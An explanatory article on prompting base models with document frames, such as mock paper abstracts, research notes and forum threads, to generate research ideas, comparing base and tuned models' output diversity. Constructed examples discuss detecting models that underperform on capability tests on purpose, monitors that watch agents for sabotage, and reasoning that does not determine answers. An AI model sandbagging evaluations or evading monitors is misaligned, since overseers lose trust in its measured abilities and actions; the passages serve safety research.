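# Prompting base models with papers, expert notes and forum posts to get research ideas and criticism

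## What a base model does with a prompt, and why researchers write it a document

A base model is a language model trained only to continue text. Given the first half of a page, it produces a plausible second half. Since 2020 a fairly small group of people, many of them in AI alignment (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend), have used base models to generate research ideas and objections to their own ideas. They write the opening of a document in which an idea would naturally come next, rather than asking the model for one. The opening might be the abstract of an unwritten paper or the first lines of a hostile referee report, and the model continues it. Such an opening is called a document frame, and the text the model adds is a continuation.

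Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on tuned models, which are base models that a company has trained further to follow instructions, hold a conversation or reason at length. Users can simply ask a tuned model a question. Asking a base model a question often fails where giving it a document works, because of how the model was trained.

### Next-token prediction

Language models process text as tokens, which are mostly short words or pieces of longer ones. To train a base model, developers run an enormous amount of human writing through it. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model to give the actual next token a higher probability. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) explain that for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, the only "right answer" at any step was the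 token that came next in the source, across hundreds of gigabytes of text. The procedure rewards truth or usefulness only where the true or useful thing is also what people tended to write.

What comes out of training is a probability distribution over continuations. For a prompt $x$ and a continuation $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}).$$

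To sample from this distribution, the software picks a token at random, weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, has the model compute new probabilities for the longer text, and picks again. Two runs from the same prompt can produce quite different documents, so a reader can learn little from one output about what else the model might have written.

The tokens a base model has already generated are part of its context, just like the words the user typed. Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus point out in *Cyborgism* (2023) that a mistake in the text so far is therefore evidence that more will follow, since flawed documents usually continue with more mistakes.

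Temperature controls how random the choice of the next token is. At temperature $T$, the software raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged, 0.5 changes them to about 78, 20 and 2 percent, and 2 changes them to about 47, 33 and 19 percent. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable token, which suits arithmetic better than a search for ideas.

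The model can also take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its context window. GPT-3's context window held 2,048 tokens, roughly three pages. Anything specific to the user's situation, including today's date, has to be in that window. Changing the preceding text to change what the model writes next is called conditioning. The only other ways a user can control a base model are adjusting the sampling settings and choosing among its outputs.

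### The same question, asked and framed

In a well-known example published by OpenAI, GPT-3 was given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences". Instead of explaining the moon landing, it continued with four more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, described the same failure to Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*. The output is reasonable as a prediction, because a page that contains one such request may well be a worksheet, and worksheets contain more of them.

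Research questions run into the same trouble. The following example is constructed, outputs included. Take the question:

> How could an evaluator tell a model that can't do a task from a model that can do it but underperforms on the test?

A base model might continue it like this:

> How large should the test set be? Does it matter whether the evaluator has access to the weights? Discuss with reference to two of the set readings.

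Or like this:

> I'm asking because my team ran into it last month and I couldn't find an existing thread. Mods, please move this if it's in the wrong place.

Now put the same question as the opening of a research note:

> Working notes, 14 March. Telling "can't" from "doesn't" in capability tests.
>
> Comparing scores across prompts got us nowhere, because a low score looks the same in both cases. What finally separated the two groups was

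A likely sort of continuation:

> We fine-tuned each model on twenty worked solutions. The models that lacked the skill gained a few points. Those that had it went almost straight to their ceiling, as you'd expect if the training only had to restore the behaviour.

That is at least an idea one could argue about. The heading and date in the opening make the text a researcher's notes, which rules out an exam sheet. The sentence about comparing scores rules out the most obvious answer, and because the last sentence breaks off where it does, the next few tokens almost have to name a method. The drawback is that the opening implies an experiment, so the continuation reports one, and the twenty worked solutions and the gains are entirely made up.

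Reynolds and McDonell's general rule is that a prompt should fit the continuation one wants and also be "inconsistent with undesired continuations". In their example, when the prompt is "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence, GPT-3's most common failure is to add another French sentence. If the prompt instead labels the sentence "French:" and ends on a new line with "English:", hardly anything except a translation can follow.

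They measured the difference on two sizes of GPT-3 using BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. On the larger model, OpenAI's original request format scored 18.7, the two labels alone scored 33.3, and a one-line story about a "masterful French translator" scored 32.9. Ten worked examples in their version of OpenAI's format scored 27.9, though on the smaller model the ten examples scored slightly higher than the labels alone.

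This result was measured on base models, but on only one task. Reynolds and McDonell noticed that when the model failed under OpenAI's format, it often hadn't attempted a translation at all. They didn't separate those cases from poor translations, so much of the improvement may come from getting the model to attempt the task. Similarly, a frame can get the model to propose a research idea without making the idea any good.

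In a larger and more recent study, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether six base models would answer bare questions, using 500 competition maths problems. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each output answered the question, correctly or not, or merely continued the text. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the researchers wrapped the question in a template that begins "A conversation between User and Assistant". This template also presents the question as part of a document, in this case the opening of a transcript.

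The Qwen2.5 models, by contrast, answered every time without a template. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models' pretraining data contained questions and answers joined together. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 percent over five maths benchmarks without a template and 0.0 percent with the conversation template.

So the label "base" doesn't guarantee much about a recent model. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) raises the related concern that Llama and Mistral may have been trained on the output of other language models, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of it. A simple precaution is to prompt the model with a bare question a few times. If it answers politely every time, its training text probably contained a lot of question-and-answer material, and findings about older base models may not apply to it.

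### Changing the model, or changing the text

There are two ways to deal with a model that continues a question instead of answering it. The first is to train it further, as OpenAI did to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), people wrote demonstrations of good responses and ranked several model outputs for the same prompt. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to produce outputs that the second model scored highly.

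This tuning took less than 2 percent as much compute and data as the original training, and OpenAI thinks of it mainly as unlocking abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach by prompting. It worked very well by the standard OpenAI had set, since its raters preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the base model with 175 billion.

The second way is to leave the model untuned and write it a better document. This takes more work, which isn't worth it for most purposes. People who do it for research ideas usually say that tuning narrows the range of the model's output, a claim that needs separate evidence.

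The practice rests on a view of what a base model predicts. Reynolds and McDonell describe its output as a distribution over how "any person could continue that prompt", so the model resembles many possible authors at once rather than one fixed author. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue for a current version of this view, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

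In symbols, with $a$ standing for a kind of author,

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(a \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, a).$$

A bare question leaves the weights $p(a \mid x)$ spread over examiners, students and people posting on forums. The research note moves most of the weight to somebody who has worked on the problem, and this implied writer is the simulated author. The sum is only a way of reasoning about prompts, and using it doesn't require believing that the network holds a list of authors and works through it.

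A prompt that asks for "the expert" may get the person whom people mention most. Reynolds and McDonell print a story prompt about an "Expert Generator", a machine that finds the person best qualified to answer a question, living or dead, real or fictional. The question is what humankind should do to ensure that artificial general intelligence is aligned. The machine's screen shows Elon Musk, and the narrator remarks that he had expected a philosopher or a computer scientist. Presumably Musk's name often appears near that question in internet text, and the model learned the association.

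### The four usual documents

Most frames for research ideas and criticism are versions of one of these:

- A future paper. The user writes a title, authors, a date some way ahead and the start of an abstract. What naturally follows is a claimed result and the method behind it.
- An expert's notes, like the constructed example above. Notes needn't be polished, so half-formed ideas and next steps are in keeping with the genre.
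- A critic's reply. The user's own proposal goes into the prompt, followed by the first words of a referee report or a rebuttal, and the continuation has to find something wrong with it.
- A forum thread, where the proposal is the opening post and the model writes the comments. Several commenters can disagree with the post, and with one another, in a single continuation.

The last three have some precedent in published accounts of the practice. The Expert Generator resembles the expert's notes but is fictional. In *Cyborgism*, janus reports developing and criticising alignment ideas in dialogue with simulated researchers, and generating comment sections for drafts in the style of LessWrong, a forum where much alignment discussion takes place.

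### Where the practice came from

Prompting base models began as play. Gwern Branwen's *GPT-3 Creative Fiction* (2020) records experiments with GPT-3 through OpenAI's test access in June 2020, mostly poems, parodies and stories, and gives advice on how to get the best responses. Others used GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on it. Reynolds and McDonell wrote that most of what people knew about prompting had spread through blogs and social media, and their paper was an early attempt to organize it.

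In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT, janus published the essay *Simulators*. Earlier alignment writers had sorted hypothetical AI systems into agents that pursue a goal, genies that carry out orders and oracles that answer questions. In the essay, janus describes GPT as a simulator, which can produce text as if from any of these. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* summarises the essay as saying that GPT itself is none of them.

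*Cyborgism* applied the idea to alignment research, proposing that a person closely steer a base model instead of handing tasks to an automated assistant. In its appendix, janus describes working with GPT-3 base models by generating many continuations and continuing from the best. janus would embed a concept in a story, a comment thread or an instruction manual and see how the model's text developed it. It had become a running joke that when a collaborator suggested an idea, it had already appeared in GPT's output days or months before.

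Even so, janus reported that GPT-3 had "not been massively directly helpful" for alignment research because it was too weak, and that it had helped mostly by teaching janus how such models behave. Kees and janus also concede that much of the evidence for their approach is anecdotal. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and much stronger base models have appeared since, so janus's assessment is a poor guide to what the method can do now, though an enthusiast's testimony about a newer model would not be much better.

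Anyone who wants to use the method therefore needs to find out whether the document frame improves the ideas or only makes the output look like ideas. They also need to find out whether a reader can identify the good continuations if, say, only two out of fifty deserve an afternoon's work.

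## Choosing a base model, a tuned model or both

The main argument for using a base model is that its outputs vary more, and a researcher who expects to find two good ideas in fifty needs that variety. The main argument for a tuned model is that any single output is more likely to make sense. Both claims have decent evidence, though nearly all of it comes from poems, maths problems and product ideas rather than research proposals.

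Researchers call it mode collapse when a model gives near-identical answers to repeated requests. *NOVELTYBENCH* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) prints five answers that GPT-4o, a tuned model, gave when asked for the best car to get in 2023. All five recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Eight people at the same university named eight different cars.

### How tuning narrows the output

Developers tune a model in up to three stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimisation on pairs of answers with one marked as better, and reinforcement learning. The reward in the last stage can come from a scoring model, as it did for InstructGPT, or from an automatic check. Each stage makes some answers more likely and others less likely.

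A little mathematics shows how strong the effect can be in the third stage. Developers often add a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting away from the starting model $p$. If $r(x, y)$ is the reward for output $y$ to prompt $x$, the distribution that best trades reward against the penalty is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a model initially gives three ideas with probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 percent, and their rewards are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probabilities end up at about 89, 10.5 and 0.4 percent, so the third idea practically disappears even though it earned half the reward of the first.

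Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the narrowing stage by stage in Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters. They drew sixteen outputs per prompt on fifteen tasks and compared them using an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors that lie close together when their meanings are similar. The average distance between two outputs for the same prompt was 0.32 for the base model, 0.11 for the version tuned to answer directly (Instruct) and 0.12 for the version tuned to reason at length first (Think).

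Most of the loss came early, in fine-tuning. The Think models, trained on the outputs of only two teacher models, lost 62 percent of the base model's diversity at that stage. The Instruct models, trained on a wider range of sources, lost 38 percent in fine-tuning and another 23 points in preference optimisation. Six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93 percent on average. So how much diversity a model loses depends a lot on the training data, and training on a reward doesn't always narrow the output as sharply as in the example above.

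The loss of variety in a tuned model's ideas is easy to miss when reading. On a story-writing task, the Think model used a much more varied vocabulary than the base model, but its stories were more alike. Somebody skimming fifty proposals from a tuned model could easily mistake differences in wording for differences in ideas.

Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. This lowered accuracy on the harder tasks and did not restore the base model's diversity. They sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, below the 1.0 that the base model's developers recommend, so their results probably understate how varied the base model's outputs can be.

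### What the extra variety is worth

Some of the variety in a base model's outputs comes from mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much diversity was lost in tuning on tasks with checkable answers, first among all outputs and then among only the correct ones. When they counted only correct outputs, 83 percent of the loss remained on a test of following formatting instructions, and 38 percent remained on a set of short programming problems. Research ideas have no answer key, so nobody can make the same comparison for them.

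Tuned models are more reliable. On grade-school maths problems, the base model was right on 56 percent of attempts and the Think model on 93 percent. But with sixteen attempts per problem, every model, including the base model, found at least one correct answer to between 94 and 97 percent of the problems.

The base model's lower accuracy matters little where answers are quick to check, but checking a research idea can take an afternoon. Accuracy matters even more for long arguments. If each step of a five-step argument were as hard as one of those maths problems, and errors were independent, the Think model would get all five steps right about 70 percent of the time and the base model about 6 percent. Factual recall may follow the same pattern, where the knowledge comes from pretraining and tuning makes it easier to bring out, but the maths result doesn't establish that.

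The trade-off between variety and quality is most obvious in writing. By an automated measure of how many really different outputs a set contains, sixteen base-model stories were equivalent to about 6.9 different stories, and sixteen tuned-model stories to about 2.6. A language model acting as judge still preferred the tuned stories more than 97 percent of the time.

Human judges were more divided on poems. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with two tuned versions, all with 70 billion parameters. For each of four topics, people compared random pairs from a set of 15 four-line poems, five from each model. On every topic, the poem they ranked most original came from the base model, while the one they ranked most pleasant came from a tuned version. A base-model poem was also the overall favorite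 on one topic, although the base model's typical poem ranked low, at 10.5 out of 15.

The base model did badly on average but well in the contest, which looks at the best of a set. Somebody sifting ideas also cares about the best of a set, though four winning poems are not much evidence. Preference correlated with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). West and Potts suggest that tuned models write pleasantly because developers tune them on people's preferences. A similar tendency to please the reader could soften criticism of a research proposal, although the poems don't test this. That concern is part of why people who want objections look for a model without the assistant's manner.

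Their other experiments used tasks where predictability is a fault. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned versions leaned heavily towards 7. The base model also produced 7 most often, but its distribution was much flatter. West and Potts then had the models play rock paper scissors against a program that could see their probabilities and always countered the most likely move. The 70-billion-parameter base model lost 15 more rounds per hundred than it won, while Meta's own tuned version lost 50 more than it won. When the tuned models produced ten numbers in one go, though, they spread them far more evenly, because they had the earlier numbers in view and avoided repeating them more than a random process would.

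### Getting variety out of tuned models

That last result suggests an easy alternative to a base model. Zhang and colleagues gave twenty tuned models 1,100 open-ended requests, drew ten independent answers to each request from each model, and counted how many were distinct, meaning that a person who had seen one would benefit from seeing another. They used a trained classifier to judge this, and it agreed with human labels on 79 percent of test pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.8 distinct answers out of ten, and GPT-4o averaged 2.9.

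The smallest Llama model, with about a billion parameters, reached 6.7. But on a score that also accounted for quality, it got 2.8 out of ten, below GPT-4o's 3.3. The benchmark included no base models, so it shows how narrow tuned models are but not whether a base model would do better on the same requests.

For a hundred of the requests, Zhang and colleagues tried other ways of asking. Rewording the request or telling the model to be original helped only slightly. Keeping the earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one worked better. With that method, three leading models roughly matched the variety of eight human writers. All eight were co-authors of the paper, so a wider group of people would presumably have given more varied answers.

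*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in independent sampling of ideas for products under $50 aimed at college students. GPT-4o's ideas were much more alike when it produced each one in a fresh session than when it produced many in one session.

The same study also pooled ideas from different companies' models, taking 25 each from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. On a scale where higher means more diverse, the pool scored 0.763 and a set of human ideas scored 0.773, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But GPT-4 Turbo, the best single model, scored 0.756 alone, so pooling added very little. It mostly protected the user from picking a bad model, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored 0.495 and kept proposing desk organisers. Every model in the pool was tuned, and it is an open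 question whether adding a base model would have increased diversity further.

The same data show that a more varied set of ideas can be a worse one. Ideas from GPT-4 were about seven times as likely as human ideas to land in the top tenth for purchase intent, even though as a set they were much less diverse. The less a human idea resembled the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less people wanted to buy the product. Consumers probably favour familiar products more than researchers favour familiar ideas, but ideas are often strange because they are bad.

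### Variety among samples and distance from existing text

One study appears to contradict the case for base models outright. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, report that instruction tuning makes a model's output more novel. They worked with SmolLM and SmolLM2, two small model families whose pretraining text is public, and searched all of that text for the passages closest in meaning to each output. With $\phi$ for the embedding and $C$ for the pretraining text, they define the novelty of an output $y$ as

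$$\min_{d \in C}\bigl(1 - \cos(\phi(y), \phi(d))\bigr),$$

which is the distance to the nearest thing the model read in pretraining. In practice they scored similarity, and divided it by the similarity of comparable human writing so that scores for different lengths and subjects would be comparable. Variety among $k$ samples is a different quantity, the average distance between the samples themselves:

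$$\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1 - \cos(\phi(y_i), \phi(y_j))\bigr).$$

The findings don't conflict, because tuning could well move a model's samples further from its pretraining text and also make them more alike. For example, a model that gives one unprecedented idea fifty times scores high on novelty relative to that text and zero on diversity among samples.

Davydov and colleagues kept only answers they judged correct, to avoid counting nonsense as novel. In SmolLM2, the tuned models' answers were further from the pretraining text than the base models' answers on maths, factual questions and rewriting. In the older SmolLM family, the effect was clear only on factual questions. Researchers looking for ideas want answers that are both correct and novel, so the result counts against preferring base models by default.

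There are reasons to be cautious about this evidence. The largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters. The search covered only pretraining text, so a tuned model that repeated its fine-tuning examples could look novel. The paper's own example also suggests that at least some of the extra novelty may be error that got past the filter. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, the base model answers that it isn't harmful, which closely matches its training text. The tuned model warns of a blockage in the digestive system and scores as far more novel, but the reference answer is that the gum passes through.

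Another result favours long prompts for both kinds of model. The models' output differed more from the pretraining text when they continued a 1,000-token passage than when they wrote without one. A detailed document frame also gives a model a long passage to continue, although the passages in this test were ordinary documents, not ones designed to draw out an idea.

### Drafting with a base model and refining with a tuned one

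It's possible to use a base model for range and a tuned one for sense. Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025), in *BARE*, short for Base-Refine, did this to produce training data. For grade-school maths problems the procedure went as follows:

1. The base model receives a short description of the kind of problem wanted, three examples, and a marker for the start of another example. It writes the next problem and its solution. This is a document frame, in the form of a worksheet that breaks off.
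2. A tuned model receives each draft separately, with instructions to correct errors, clear up ambiguities and match the style of the examples without changing the theme.

They tested the problems by training a small model on a thousand of them and then giving it 500 standard problems to solve. Before the training, it solved 21.8 percent of the standard problems. The Llama models in the table are the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Lower similarity means more varied problems.

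| Model that drafts | Model that refines | Average similarity | Small model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, tuned | none | 0.421 | 17.8% |
| Llama, base | none | 0.313 | 22.4% |
| Llama, tuned | Llama, tuned | 0.422 | 25.4% |
| Llama, base | Llama, tuned | 0.305 | 29.8% |
| Llama, tuned | GPT-4o | 0.421 | 30.8% |
| Llama, base | GPT-4o | 0.302 | 35.8% |

Refinement hardly changes the similarity, so any variety in the final set must come from the drafts. Replacing the tuned drafter with the base model added about 4 or 5 points of accuracy. Replacing Llama with GPT-4o as the refiner added 5 or 6, so a better refiner helped about as much as a more varied drafter. With 500 test problems, a gap of 4 or 5 points could partly be luck, though the base drafter did better with both refiners.

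Zhu and colleagues also report some figures inconsistently. They once give 32.8 percent where their tables have 29.8. More importantly, they give the accuracy for unrefined tuned problems as 17.8 percent in one table and 22.4 percent in another, and their headline claim of a 101 percent improvement depends on the lower figure.

The paper's most intuitive demonstration of range used messages from twenty internet newsgroups, with the model choosing the topic. In 500 messages, the base model covered 19 of the 20 topics, missing only one on religion. The tuned model covered 14 topics (70 percent) according to the paper's text, but 60 percent, which would be 12 topics, according to the chart's caption. By either count, it missed at least six topics, most of which the base model covered.

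On a task about predicting the output of programs, however, problems from the combination gave slightly worse results than problems from the tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama alone (25.6 against 26.0 percent). The base model's drafts for that task were more alike than the tuned model's because it kept repeating phrases from the examples in its prompt. The same repetition is worth checking for when a document frame includes sample ideas.

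Zhu and colleagues also tried showing GPT-4o its earlier problems and asking for a different one. Similarity fell only from 0.427 to 0.398, still well above the base model's 0.313. This is less encouraging than the result from Zhang and colleagues, perhaps because a person can find two problems usefully different even when their embeddings are close. For research ideas, the person's judgment seems more relevant than embedding similarity.

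Moving the procedure from maths problems to research takes a different second instruction. In this constructed example, a base model has continued a set of working notes about monitors, which are models that watch another model's actions for signs of sabotage:

> We gave up asking the monitor how suspicious each transcript looked. Instead, we had it predict the agent's next three actions, and we read the transcripts where its predictions were worst. That caught nine of eleven.

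The instruction to the tuned model might be:

> Keep the mechanism in this note, even if you would have chosen another. Treat any results in it as invented. State the idea as a claim that an experiment could refute, and describe the cheapest such experiment.

A good refinement would omit the nine out of eleven figure and present the hypothesis that prediction failures identify sabotage better than suspicion ratings do. The test would be to rank the same transcripts both ways, knowing in advance which were sabotaged, and compare the top of each list.

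When the tuned model refines a draft, it may replace an odd idea with a familiar one. The problems in the maths experiment stayed varied, but it's easy to notice when a problem is no longer about hot dogs. A research mechanism can turn into a similar, more popular one without anyone noticing, so it makes sense to keep each draft next to its refinement.

### Which base models are available

The leading commercial models come only in tuned form, so the realistic comparison is usually between a base model one can download and a stronger tuned model one can rent. Llama 3.1 is a common choice of base model in experiments. West and Potts ran the 70-billion-parameter version on four workstation graphics cards, storing it at reduced precision to make it fit.

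The largest recent option in these sources is from the American company Arcee AI, which in early 2026 released three versions of a model with about 400 billion parameters. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, the announcement of the release, they are:

- TrueBase, a snapshot after 10 trillion tokens of pretraining, with no instruction data.
- Base, the finished pretrained model, after 17 trillion tokens.
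- Preview, a lightly tuned version for chat.

Arcee AI released TrueBase under the Apache 2.0 licence, so the download is free, but running the model requires a server with several large graphics cards or a company that hosts it. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take about 400 gigabytes of memory, nearly six times as much as the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The model uses only 13 billion parameters for any one token, which saves computation but not memory, since all the parameters have to be loaded. The free access that Arcee advertised through OpenRouter, a service for using many companies' models, was for the tuned Preview. The $20 million in the announcement is what Arcee spent on the whole project, including salaries.

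Arcee AI claims that most "base" releases have some instruction data mixed in. The company gives no evidence and is promoting TrueBase, a model trained without such data, but the claim would help explain why the Qwen2.5 base models answered every bare question that Liu and colleagues gave them. TrueBase's training data isn't purely human writing, though. Arcee's data supplier generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the full training run of 17 trillion tokens. Only 7 trillion of those came after the TrueBase snapshot, so if all the synthetic text was used, TrueBase was trained on at least a trillion tokens of it.

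Instruction data added late in a base model's training can plausibly teach it to answer questions, but needn't make its outputs as narrow as a tuned model's. The Olmo 3 base model had been through a late training phase of 100 billion tokens, which is when instruction data is usually added, if at all. Its outputs were still nearly three times as far apart as those of its tuned descendants. This evidence comes from one model family at a modest size.

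Trinity's two base versions would allow a more direct comparison because they come from the same training run. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the finished Base model also had 7 trillion more tokens and a gradual reduction of the learning rate, which usually improves a model. TrueBase may well be the weaker reasoner as a result. For a particular project, it's enough to draw ten continuations of the same document frame from each candidate and count the ideas that differ.

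### Choosing by task

A base model is better for getting a wide range of ideas, provided somebody is willing to discard most of the output. This is useful at the start of a project, when the researcher doesn't know which approaches exist, or when looking for unexpected objections. If no base model is available, the best substitute is to ask a tuned model for one alternative after another in the same conversation, then repeat this with models from other companies.

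A tuned model, preferably the strongest available, is better for work that needs depth, such as working out a derivation, designing an experiment or checking whether an objection defeats a proposal. These tasks require many correct steps in a row, so one sound attempt is worth more than a varied set of attempts.

Many projects need breadth and then depth, and the BARE order suits them. The base model drafts ideas, a person discards the hopeless ones, and a tuned model develops the rest one at a time. Before paying to host a large base model, though, it's worth collecting thirty ideas from tuned models by the cheaper method. If a short trial with a smaller base model adds nothing good to that list, the larger one may not be worth the cost of hosting.

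## Writing a document whose continuation is a research idea

With any base model, the prompt has to be a document whose most likely continuation is an idea. A former housemate of janus explains this principle in *preface to simulacra and simulation selections from the work*, an introduction to janus's collected essays. GPT-3 sorted lists of numbers better when the prompt looked like an online tutorial demonstrating Python's sorting function. Tutorials nearly always print the correct output, so a correctly sorted list was the natural continuation.

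No kind of document has a good new research idea in a predictable place. The preface treats this as the basic weakness of base models, because it's hard to write a document that would naturally continue with something as useful as bug-free code. Its author recalls that people in janus's house tried and failed to predict stock prices with the base version of GPT-4. A frame can still make it very likely that the model will write a proposal, and it can rule out some of the dullest ones.

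OpenAI's *How to work with large language models* lists four ways to prompt a model: give it an instruction, begin the desired text and let it complete the rest, describe a situation for it to play out, or demonstrate the task with examples. A document frame uses the last three without an instruction.

### The parts of a frame

The type of document matters most because it determines what can plausibly follow. Anthropic gives books, news articles, code and web forum conversations as examples of what base models learn to continue. A good type for getting research ideas is common in the training data and is one where people state new ideas. Papers meet both conditions. Private notebooks also contain new ideas, but few researchers publish theirs, so a model's version of one is presumably based partly on blogs and novels.

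The title should state the problem and any constraint on the solution, but not the method. "Detecting Unused Reasoning by Paraphrase" specifies the method, whereas "Detecting Unused Reasoning Without Access to Weights" leaves it open and rules out a large class of answers that the researcher couldn't use.

Author, date and venue follow, and from these the model can infer the field and standard of work. *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*, an essay on making language models behave more like statistical models, points out that a base model also infers things from the header's structure and from which details are present or missing. An author line might lead the model to write in an academic style because academic papers usually have author lines, and a date of 2030 might lead it to write science fiction. The essay proposes fixing this by training models on consistently labelled documents.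 Someone using an existing model can't do that, but can copy the header of a real document of the right type, including routine details such as affiliations and keywords.

The background comes next and covers definitions, recent findings the model may not know about, and approaches that have already failed. Listing the failures discourages the model from proposing them again. Writing the background well and judging the model's output both take knowledge of the field, so the method suits specialists better than newcomers. A longer prompt also helps. Early users of GPT-3 found that when it repeated itself mindlessly, the prompt was usually short or unnatural, or the temperature was low.

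Worked examples are optional. They show the model the desired format and level of detail, but GPT-3's users ran into several problems with them. The model could treat separate examples as parts of one story and carry details from one into the next, or copy an accidental pattern, such as every example being about the same dataset. Examples could also make the whole document look like a study guide, which tends to make the continuation generic. Using more examples, and more varied ones, reduces the first two problems. Stating in the document that the items are independent may also help.

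### Where the text stops

The last words of the prompt have a large effect for their length. The idea has to be what someone writing the document would write next, and it can't already be in the prompt.

If the text stops too late, the model only elaborates. *Are Language Models Deprived of Electric Sleep?* describes doing this deliberately with text-davinci-002, a tuned descendant of GPT-3. The user supplied a title and a key sentence, tidied up the model's output, added another key sentence, and repeated this five or six times to get a five-paragraph essay. This is a sensible way to draft an essay one already has in mind, but it is weak evidence that the model can supply the main point, because the user did so at every step. A base model given an abstract that explains how the method works can also only elaborate, and the resulting introduction can look impressive while adding nothing.

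If the prompt ends too early, the model can write other material before it gets to the idea. Many papers spend three paragraphs on why the problem matters, so "In this paper, we study" may well lead to three paragraphs about that. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* describes a more general problem, which is that something much simpler than the wanted text can also satisfy the conditions. Its example comes from a thought experiment about selecting possible worlds by their outcomes, where the user hopes for a useful paper and gets one containing only the words "Do not mess with time". A frame announcing a breakthrough also has simpler continuations, and the text might turn out to be a press release or a story whose narrator never explains what the scientists discovered.

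Ending the document mid-sentence leaves less room for these. The grammar of the fragment also determines what sort of thing comes next. After "We therefore", a writer usually reports an action. An observation has to follow "What we had overlooked was that", and "This breaks down when" calls for a limitation.

A colleague can check a prompt by reading it. If they can work out the idea from it, the prompt already contains the idea. If they can continue it with a natural paragraph that proposes nothing, the prompt stops too early. Deleting any space after the last word also helps. Many models process a word and the space before it as a single token, so a trailing space makes the normal next token unavailable.

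A document can also describe what the user wants as if it already existed. In *Cyborgism*, janus recalls writing fiction with GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, whose interface couldn't show a story's alternative branches. A character in one story mentioned a "Loom Space". In a copy of the story, janus had another character ask about it, and one continuation included an operating manual that described an interface for navigating branching texts. janus later built such a tool and called it Loom.

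This is a rare published case where a base model's text described something that a researcher then made. But janus already wanted an interface that saved branches as a tree, and had built a program that generated several continuations at once. By janus's account, the manual put into words something already on janus's mind, and it couldn't have appeared if janus hadn't repeatedly selected among continuations. The model probably contributed a name and a clearer description more than the basic idea.

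### Three frames for one problem

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out why the model gave that answer. Sometimes the written reasoning isn't what determined the answer. The research problem is how to detect this without examining the model's weights.

The templates and continuations below are invented. The remarks on what each template produces are based on how the genre works and on practitioners' reports about older base models, not on a controlled comparison.

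**A future paper**

> **Testing Whether Written Reasoning Determines the Answer, Without Access to Weights**
>
> M. Okonjo, T. Lindqvist and R. Basu
>
> Workshop on Evaluating Reasoning Models, November 2028
>
> **Abstract.** Language models that reason in writing do not always use what they write. Current tests plant a hint in the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it, so they detect only influences that the tester thought of in advance. We present a test that needs no planted hint and no access to weights, and we describe the cases in which it fails.
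>
> **1. Introduction.** A hint test answers a narrow question: did this hint change the answer without appearing in the reasoning? Cutting the reasoning short is more general, but on an easy question the model gives the same answer either way. Both methods interfere with a single run. Ours compares many runs of the same question. If the written reasoning determines the answer, then

A good continuation might be:

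> runs that end in different answers should first diverge in the text before the answer, at a step a reader can identify. If two runs reason similarly to the end but give different answers, something other than the written reasoning caused the difference.

This frame tends to produce one idea in some detail, with a reason why it might work and a comparison with earlier methods. The sentence about comparing many runs gives away part of the idea. Deleting it would give the model more freedom, but the continuations would probably be vaguer. The promise to describe failures is meant to make the model describe the method's limitations as well as the method itself.

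The main risk is that the model will make up accuracy figures, lists of tested models and references, because papers report results and cite other papers. Ending each continuation after the paragraph that explains the method avoids most of this.

Once the abstract also claims that a test exists, the rest of the document has to support that claim, so the introduction may fluently defend a method that can't work. Users of GPT-3 saw the same thing with exam questions. When the model gave its verdict first, the reasoning that followed mostly justified it.

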